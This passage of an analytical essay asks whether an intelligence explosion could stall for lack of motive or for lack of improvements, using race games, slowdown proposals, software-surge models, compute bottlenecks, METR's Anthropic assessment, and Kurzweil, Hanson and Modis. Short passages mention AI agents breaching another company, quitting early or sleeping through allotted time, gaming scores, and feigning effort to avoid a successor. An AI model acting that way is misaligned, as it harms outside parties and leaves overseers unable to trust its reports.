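| Half as much | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
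| None | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

When a second start adds less damage, the race depends more on expectations and becomes less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like a stag hunt. This is encouraging, because a stag hunt is easier to resolve.

The game leaves out the fear of domination. Suppose a player who holds back while the other starts also loses its independence, which lowers its payoff by 1. Compared with holding back, starting is then worth 2 − r if the other player starts, and still 1 − r if it doesn't. Even if the damage fully adds up, there are now two equilibria for any r between 1 and 2. A player who would never start such a project alone might start one to avoid being dominated by the other player's project.

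If one of the players disappears, the other gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by holding back. It starts if r is below 1, as it would have in the prisoner's dilemma, because it still ignores the damage to everyone else. Losing a rival changes the outcome only where there were two equilibria and the players had settled on the bad one. If the two players merge instead, and the new owner bears both shares of the damage, it gets 1 − 2r from a single start and holds back if r is above 1/2. So a merger or a binding agreement could prevent a project that the outright winner of a race would start.

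Players who hold back in any of these games still want the benefit of 1, but they have a stronger reason not to build better AI. If somebody made the technology safer, they would start building it.

### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that includes mandatory risk assessments, tests by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei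 also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

If these proposals succeeded, AI progress would slow because people wanted it to. In Chalmers's terms this would be a motivational defeater, but developers would still have something to gain by continuing, so they would have to monitor each other. Developers who had lost interest in better AI would not need monitoring. Developers who have chosen to slow down can also say what would make them speed up again. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It notes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges.

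In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted some of its work without losing the motive to make progress. After its agents breached another company, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On August 7, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions on that model. In the following week, the reinforcement-learning work in OpenAI's analysis used 59.2% less computing power on models of Astra's class and 17.2% more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If the researchers had lost interest in progress, they would have left the chips idle instead of using them for other models.

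Figures for how much research AI does could mislead anyone trying to tell whether AI systems have lost the motive to improve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that its numbers would probably shift if developers coordinated to slow down. In that case, a fall in the share of research that Claude leads might mean only that people had decided to do more of it themselves. Unused computing power, or a company that declined a cheap and safe improvement, would be better evidence that the motive had gone.

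The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for research on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He reasoned that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. This seems too strong, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to the rival. The lead would keep passing from one company to another, which would also prevent the long one-sided lead that discourages laggards in Aghion's model. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but he thought a company that calls for a slowdown should begin by not using its own best model to go faster.

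A slowdown like the one Amodei proposes would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. Suppose a model counts as "much stronger" when it has twice the ability of the last model that had to wait. A hundredfold increase takes seven doublings, so seven waits of 60 to 90 days would add 14 to 21 months. The delay would be longer if evaluators found problems that nobody could fix, because the government could then block the next training run for as long as the problems lasted.

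## A surge in AI software that runs out of improvements

AI companies and their systems might stay fully motivated and still run out of ways to make AI better. In Chalmers's example, one system is 10% more capable than its maker, its successor gains another 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The gains never reach zero, but together they raise ability only about 21% above the starting level. Ability levels off in much the same way when motivation halves with each generation, as in the model of Boyden's case. But stronger motivation would not help in Chalmers's example, because every system is already doing its best. Chalmers therefore counted diminishing returns as a structural obstacle.

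How quickly returns diminish is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it most closely for software.

### How a software surge speeds up and ends

An AI system's software includes its network architecture, training methods, data and the programs that surround the model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the research that improves this software. Each improvement would make the AI researchers more capable or let more of them run on the same chips, so they would find the next improvement sooner. This cycle could be fast because it needs no new chips or factories.

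Whether it speeds up depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software doubles in efficiency whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. Two effects compete. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But twice as efficient software lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling therefore takes

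2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and if r is 1/2, it takes twice as long.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r fixed at 1/2, ten doublings take about 511 years. With r fixed at 2, infinitely many doublings fit into 21 months, which is impossible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that simple models of an intelligence explosion run to infinity, but real progress would reach limits. A realistic model needs a ceiling, and r has to fall as software approaches it.

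The best-known model of this kind comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when AI takes over the research and relies on three guesses: software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, and efficiency can grow by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches a limit and the surge ends. Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of values from these ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance that the surge would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

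The ceiling is the least certain of the three guesses. It rests partly on interviews about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and Davidson called those estimates especially speculative. He later accepted a reader's criticism that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Widening the range at the low end too would make surges that end early more likely.

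In an illustrative example of such a surge, the first doubling again takes six months, but r is 2 after that doubling and falls by 0.2 with each later one.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 10 | 4 times |
| 4th | 2.4 | 16 | 16 times |
| 6th | 1.8 | 19 | 64 times |
| 7th | 1.8 | 21 | 128 times |
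| 9th | 3.3 | 27 | 512 times |
| 10th | 9.4 | 36 | 1,024 times |
| 11th | 150 | 186 | 2,048 times |
| 12th | Never happens | | |

Efficiency grows about a thousandfold in three years. The next doubling takes twelve and a half years, and after that r is zero, so no amount of research produces another. Progress is fastest during the sixth and seventh doublings, when software is already more than halfway to the ceiling, counted in doublings. The doublings have stopped getting shorter by then, which is a warning sign, but someone who looked only at the pace would miss it and think the explosion was at full strength.

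Chalmers's series and this run both end because improvements run out, but the first would leave the world much as it was and the second probably wouldn't. The effect on the world therefore depends on how far AI gets before improvements run out, not just on whether returns diminish.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses a 1960 extrapolation of population growth to show that a period of rapid growth is weak evidence of what comes after it. The extrapolation implied that the number of people on Earth would become infinite by 2026. Growth had been accelerating, and the population reached 4 billion by 1975, but forecasters now expect it to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad notes that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and approaches infinity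 at 18. He considers sustained growth of this kind an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he doesn't think Chalmers or Bostrom supplied any.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. AI systems doing research could keep track of a large body of knowledge better than people can, which would help somewhat. But Thorstad argues that the easy ideas would still run out, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever works on it.

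Computer chips are another of his examples, but they also support a reply to him. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort by the end as it had at the start. Research productivity fell steeply, yet transistor counts doubled about 21 times while effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. If chips had done their own research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, the doublings would have come faster and faster. So ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the loop, as long as the number or speed of the researchers grows quickly enough.

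Thorstad also doubts that doubling the number of transistors would come close to doubling intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The gains look linear partly because of the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The software loop also needs only a doubling of useful research, not of intelligence. More copies of the same system could supply that if they didn't get in each other's way, but this is a serious condition, since large teams of people seldom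 meet it.

Thorstad dismisses Chalmers's comparison of Turing with the average person as a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to do what he did. Both points seem right. The example can't show that the last system in a long series will be as good at improving itself as the first.

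He also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, much as AI research would be held back if people still had to choose its direction. Physical limits could prevent other improvements. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together takes more energy than a chip can safely carry.

These arguments give strong reasons to expect growth to slow at some point, but they provide little evidence about when. Davidson and Houlden also assume that returns fall and that a ceiling exists. They disagree with Thorstad mainly about how much growth happens before the ceiling and who bears the burden of proof.

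### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Even excellent researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI that often means training a model on expensive chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting to run tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-only surge.

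How strong it is depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be labour and K computing power, each set to 1 today, and let research output be

Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace computing power. If it is below 1, each is of little use without the other. When computing power stays at 1, extra labour has these effects:

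| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 1/2 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the last row, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers there are. Each doubling of software would still take more work than the last, so progress would slow down whatever the value of r.

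Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the simpler version, labour and computing power substitute for each other easily. In the other, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest current models, they hardly substitute at all. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Otherwise, a useful test needs more computing power with every generation of models.

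The limit of 2 in the table also depends on the starting point. If a company had thousands of chips and one slow researcher, the same formula, with σ at 1/2 and today's output as the baseline, would predict that even an unlimited staff could only double its output. That is obviously wrong, because most of the chips are idle for lack of people to use them. AI companies have added chips much faster than staff, so they may be closer to this position than the formula assumes, and extra labour may help them more than it predicts.

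Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined a different bottleneck, the part of a researcher's job that isn't programming. Suppose coding used to take half of the working time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. Engineers at Anthropic were adding eight times as much code as in 2024, so either the other work limits output less strictly than this or much of the new code does little for research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his modelling. One commenter on his post said that AI let people test more product ideas for less money, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

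### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of progress inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

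The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. After also considering other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

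METR then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. As a possible explanation, one interviewee said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more of them.

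Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each contributes half and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple to double the total:

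½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

Finding software improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, as in the middle row of the table above, labour has to rise ninefold to triple the output. Easy ideas also run out faster now, so Cotra settled on a roughly tenfold rise. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated these emoji polls as very loose evidence.

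The same arithmetic implies that returns to labour fall quickly. Making overall progress four times as fast would require software progress to be seven times as fast, which would take 49 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra still thinks progress could speed up very quickly, because better models would supply the labour. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

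Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on whether improvements are running out, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

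Some doubts concern the trend itself. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Newer unreleased models make that less plausible.

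O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, accepts that the tools help but doubts the gains can continue at this rate. He argues that engineers can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but still need chips, power and clean data to find out whether the idea works, so faster work only lengthens the queue for chips. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but METR's estimate already includes any time researchers spent waiting.

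If METR is right, Anthropic's research showed no sign in late 2026 of stalling for lack of motive or for lack of improvements. But we still don't know how far away the ceiling is. In the numerical run above, the pace of progress also doubled within about the first year, and two years later progress had nearly ended.

### Telling the two stalls apart

If new AI models stop getting better, the simplest way to test whether the systems have lost their motive is to tell them to continue. If an AI that had stopped then makes real progress, as several agents did after a stop hook sent them back to work, there were still improvements to find. If it tries hard and finds nothing, improvements may have run out.

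Some systems could fail this test for other reasons. A system that games its score will report excellent progress, so the testers need a measure it can't influence. A system might also only pretend to try because it sees its successor as a threat, so the testers should give the same problem to other models and to people.

Adding effort is a less clear-cut test than giving an instruction, because extra effort usually helps a little even when returns are very low. In the run above, twice as many chips would shorten the eleventh doubling from twelve and a half years to just over six. So testers should measure how much each extra unit of effort achieves, and whether that amount is falling. They may find both problems at once, as on AutoLab, where many agents quit early and the rest slowed down.

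The order of events can also help distinguish a lack of ideas from a lack of motive. When ideas run out, results flatten first while people keep spending, often more than before. In Thorstad's example from farming, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% from 1971 to 1991, but the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Because spending rose, a lack of interest can't explain the slowdown. If people lose their motive instead, budgets, hiring and chip orders should fall while the last experiments are still paying off.

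Investors may cut spending because they expect results to flatten, even if results haven't flattened yet. What researchers were finding just before the cuts is therefore better evidence of whether improvements were running out than the cuts themselves. Spending is also weak evidence about the motives of AI systems. A company could keep paying for thousands of agents that submit their work early or, like GPT-6 Astra, sometimes sleep until the time is up. It would have to look at what the agents did with the time to notice this.

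The best evidence would probably come from ideas that nobody has tried. A company could list every experiment its researchers and agents propose, including those they reject. It could run a random sample of the rejected experiments and record how many help and by how much. If many help, the company has been neglecting improvements, and it can investigate whether it lacked interest, labour or chips. Anthropic's researchers had a backlog of untried experiments because they skipped those that took too long to implement, and they cleared some of it once AI did the implementing.

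If almost none of the experiments work, and the share that do has been falling for years, improvements are probably running out. But a list like this contains only ideas people have already had, and most of them will be variations on the current way of building AI. The test could therefore show that the current method is nearly exhausted even though a different method could still improve a lot.

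## Kurzweil and Hanson: progress as a sequence of paradigm shifts

When one way of building AI is exhausted, another may take over. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls each method of solving a problem a paradigm, and he argues that a series of paradigms can keep progress accelerating even though each one reaches a limit. The economist Robin Hanson similarly describes the world economy as long periods of steady growth separated by jumps to a much faster pace. In both accounts many people and technologies contribute, so a stall in one place matters less than it would in Good's feedback loop, which depends on each system building a better one. But progress still depends on someone wanting to develop the next paradigm when the current one stops improving.

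### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described two kinds of feedback. People use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner. And as a technology gives better value for money, people spend more on developing it.

A single paradigm follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as its potential runs out. Kurzweil claimed that this exhaustion prompts people to develop a replacement. In a later talk, he said that once people see the end coming, "this perception increases the pressure for the research to create the next" paradigm. If the replacement starts improving quickly as the old paradigm levels off, the S-curves together form one continuing exponential.

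Kurzweil developed the theory further in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which dates the singularity to 2045. He defines the singularity more broadly than an intelligence explosion, as a time when change becomes so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. He expects people to merge with their machines and multiply "our effective intelligence a billion fold" (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

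His main example is computing. He compared 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil uses the vacuum tube to show how a paradigm shift works. Engineers kept shrinking the tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum inside. By then, manufacturers were already putting transistors in radios and other small devices, so computer makers could switch to them.

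Kurzweil also gave a simple mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. If spending on computing, N, stays constant, then

dW/dt = k × W,

which gives ordinary exponential growth. If N grows exponentially too, the equation becomes dW/dt = k × N × W, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth. (The formula he printed as the solution grows more slowly than that, because of a slip in the algebra, but the equation does give a double exponential.)

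Kurzweil used this model to forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 at about $1,600 (just under $1,000 in 2001 dollars), does about 8 × 10¹³. That is about 240 times less than the forecast, or 60 times less in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second in 2000, so performance per dollar doubled about every year and a half between 2000 and 2022. Growth remained exponential, as he predicted, but its rate stopped rising.

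Kurzweil also made the bolder claim that the rate of paradigm shifts in general doubles every decade. By his account, the first tools took tens of thousands of years to develop, a shift took a century or two around the year 1000, and by 2001 it took only a few years. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, the twenty-first century will contain about 14,800 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil's figure was 20,000 because he expected the doubling itself to speed up. The claim about paradigm shifts is much harder to test than the one about computers, because someone has to decide which events count.

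### How much depends on the length of each paradigm

Suppose each paradigm makes AI ten times more capable and lasts five years. Three paradigms then give a thousandfold gain in 15 years. If each instead lasts twice as long as the one before, the same gain takes 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 years.

| Length of successive paradigms | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years each | 15 years | 30 years |
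| 5, 10, 20 years and so on | 35 years | 315 years |
| 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on | 8.75 years | 9.8 years |

A steady supply of new paradigms is therefore not enough for an explosion. In the middle row they never run out, but after the first few, most people would say that progress had stalled. In the last row, infinitely many paradigms would fit into ten years, which is impossible. Bess raises this objection to Kurzweil in *Appendix L*, arguing that a doubling time that keeps halving soon leads to absurd results. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would be extraordinarily large but finite, and a double exponential never reaches infinity. For growth to stay finite, though, something has to stop the paradigms from getting shorter at the rate he described.

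### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked at estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. He found that three modes of growth describe them well. Within each mode, the economy doubles at regular intervals.

| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
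| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 so far |

The world economy actually doubled about every 15 years at the end of the twentieth century. Hanson explained the difference by a slow transition. He combined an old mode that produces x with a new one that produces y by the same kind of formula as the earlier one for labour and computing power:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

If a is above 1, the faster mode takes over abruptly. If it is below 1, each mode makes the other more useful and the change is gradual. His estimate for farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. His estimate for industry was 0.094, which implies that the industrial mode would begin to outweigh the old one only in 2020. That would make most of the twentieth century a transition.

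Each new mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the last. If the next one does the same, the economy will double in 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson (2008) described the past jumps as 60-fold and 250-fold and gave a wider range of a week to a month. That range follows from dividing the underlying doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors. Using the observed 15 years instead gives three weeks to three months.

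The timing is less certain. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next is already overdue. If the industrial mode instead lasts for 16 doublings, as many as animal brain size went through in an earlier era, the next should arrive by about 2075. Hanson tested his method by fitting his models to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the following century. World product actually grew 37-fold. A version that adds four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth, but his preferred version, which uses the formula above, forecast only 22-fold.

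Hanson asked why an economy that could grow faster had not done so earlier. His simplest answer is that a new growth mode needs a minimum scale, such as a dense enough population or a cheap enough technology. For the next mode, he suggested machines that can do most human work, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries and few other inventions could affect so much of the economy. Companies could make these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. The machines would get cheaper as computers do, and a faster-growing economy would put more money into better computers. None of this requires the machines to become more intelligent, so an AI with no wish to improve itself could still bring about Hanson's next mode, provided that people wanted more copies of it.

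The evidence for the pattern is thin because it consists of two transitions. Hanson acknowledges in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history might also be one long acceleration without separate modes. Hanson's preferred model has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a smooth curve that accelerates to infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers, and a more flexible curve will nearly always fit better. Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, and that nobody can be sure whether the present one will.

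### Who wants the next paradigm

Once vacuum tubes can't get any smaller, computers keep getting faster only if somebody wants faster computers, notices that tubes won't provide them, and pays for something else. Kurzweil assumed such people would exist. He wrote that every point on his curves represented "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he counted changing markets among the things that keep innovation going. Hanson saw the motive as more widespread. In his account, most small gains come from the people who build and use things, so a technology improves as long as people use it, and a larger economy tries out more ideas.

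The mechanism can work without rivals. AT&T had a near-monopoly but still developed the transistor, because it wanted something smaller and more reliable than vacuum tubes for its own network. The mechanism does seem to need someone with unmet wants, though. If a singleton were satisfied with its computers, their S-curve would flatten without creating any pressure for a new paradigm.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis predicted that computing power would fall short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure by at least 25 factors of ten, mostly because people would no longer want more. He compared computing power to the speed of cars and the thinness of pocket calculators, which buyers stopped caring about. He also argued that population growth slowed because richer people find things they would rather do than have more children. In Chalmers's terms,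 these are motivational defeaters that affect the users of a technology instead of the machine.

People may stop wanting thinner calculators once they are thin enough, but they want computing for many purposes, and cheaper computing makes new uses affordable, from weather forecasts to language models. So far, falling prices have led people to buy far more computing. Modis could still be right in the long run, since his forecast concerns quantities that nobody yet has a use for.

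The motive to improve matters most between two paradigms, because a new method usually starts out worse than the old one. Suppose an established method scores 100 and improves by 5% a year, while a new one scores 20 and doubles every year. The new method overtakes the old after about two and a half years, and until then its supporters have to accept inferior results. A developer who considers only this year's results will never switch. Karpathy's autoresearch loop would reject the new method after its first five-minute test. The doggedness that Boyden thought inventors need is therefore more useful between paradigms than in the middle of an S-curve, where every improvement soon brings better results.

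A feedback loop based on one method ends when that method reaches its limit. A sequence of methods can explain why computing power grew for a century even though each technology behind it reached a limit, and why an economy that had doubled every 900 years could suddenly speed up. If progress works this way, a plateau of a few years is weak evidence that it has ended. But this account explains past growth in hindsight, and neither Kurzweil nor Hanson shows that a new paradigm has to exist whenever people want one.

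### Modis on S-curves

Modis agrees with Kurzweil that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he thinks everything else does too. The simplest S-curve is the logistic. Growth at any moment is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow, which gives

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, this looks just like an exponential. By the time the exponential runs 15% above it, the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, so only about a sevenfold increase remains. From the histories of American oil, computer chips and world population, Modis concluded that a trend which has begun to transform society has at most about 14-fold growth left.

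Modis's own forecasts suggest that a ceiling is hard to locate in advance. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold. The newest chip in his data, Intel's Poulson of 2012, had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. The H100 is a larger chip of a different kind, descended from graphics processors, but a switch to a different kind of chip is what Kurzweil's theory would predict. Modis also wrote that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it later passed 90%.

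His better argument concerns sequences of S-curves. In *There will be no singularity extended* (2011), he granted that a new curve may take over when the old one ends, but held that growth is slow in between. In his 2012 chapter, he estimated that the slow periods last about as long as the fast ones. Kurzweil's account of the transistor implies almost no slow period, because the replacement was already on sale. Which of them is right depends on how much the curves overlap.

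To illustrate, suppose every paradigm makes AI ten times more capable, and that its progress, counted in doublings, follows a logistic curve. The middle 80% of those doublings takes five years. The pace then depends on how often a new paradigm comes along:

| Time between new paradigms | Slowest pace, compared with the fastest |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 99% |
| 5 years | 67% |
| 10 years | 10% |

In the first case, nobody could tell from the total that it consisted of separate curves. In the last, progress nearly stops every ten years, and observers would conclude each time that it had ended. A smooth trend therefore suggests that researchers start on the next paradigm well before they need it. If they lost the motive to do so, the trend would stay smooth for a few more years while the existing paradigms matured.

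Modis added that a sequence of S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there is a final limit, set by how much computing matter and energy can support, but he expects it to matter only in a couple of centuries. Modis thought the larger curve could be detected sooner. In his analysis, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and become shorter towards both ends. If a technology once changed every six years and now changes every two, he would guess it is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same shortening as a sign of acceleration.

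### The choice of milestones

The two also disagree about data that Modis collected. He combined timelines from various sources into 302 turning points in the history of the universe, which clustered around 28 dates, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil used the data in a central graph in his 2005 book to show that important events come ever closer together.

Modis now warns that the data are weak. He supplied the dates for one timeline, guessed all of another, and took a third from a biology professor's class assignment. He also assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and he defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next. With importance held equal, the change is by definition larger wherever milestones are closer together. People also remember recent events better than distant ones, which would cluster the milestones near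 the present even if nothing were speeding up.

An exponential and an S-curve both fit the past milestones, but the next ones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential and in 2033, 2078 and 2146 on the S-curve. Modis published his first forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, and in an update twenty years later he reported that the exponential's milestones had not appeared. That result also depends on who counts the milestones. In his 2012 chapter he saw no obvious candidate for a new one, but that autumn a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning. He accepts that the milestone due around 2033 may turn out to be a cluster of advances that includes AI.

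### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked a different part of Kurzweil's theory. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that hardware might keep improving but argued that software would not keep up. They thought researchers would need a deep scientific understanding of the mind before they could write software as intelligent as a person, and that such understanding doesn't arrive on schedule. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job, with a computer, whose billions of transistors are identical.

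In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen claimed, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information once its repetitions are compressed, far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns that learn from experience, and that researchers need to understand only those patterns.

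AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument step by step and judges its support insufficient. It lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. AI developers have since gone furthest with the third. They trained simple, repetitive networks on enormous amounts of text and got systems with broad abilities that nobody fully understands. They needed neither the science that Allen and Greaves thought was missing nor the brain scans that Kurzweil was counting on in 2001. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research itself, where the easy ideas run out too, as Thorstad argues. But it slows work within one approach more than it slows a field that can switch approaches, and Allen and Greaves didn't foresee that AI developers would get this far without understanding or copying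 the brain.

### AI's own paradigms

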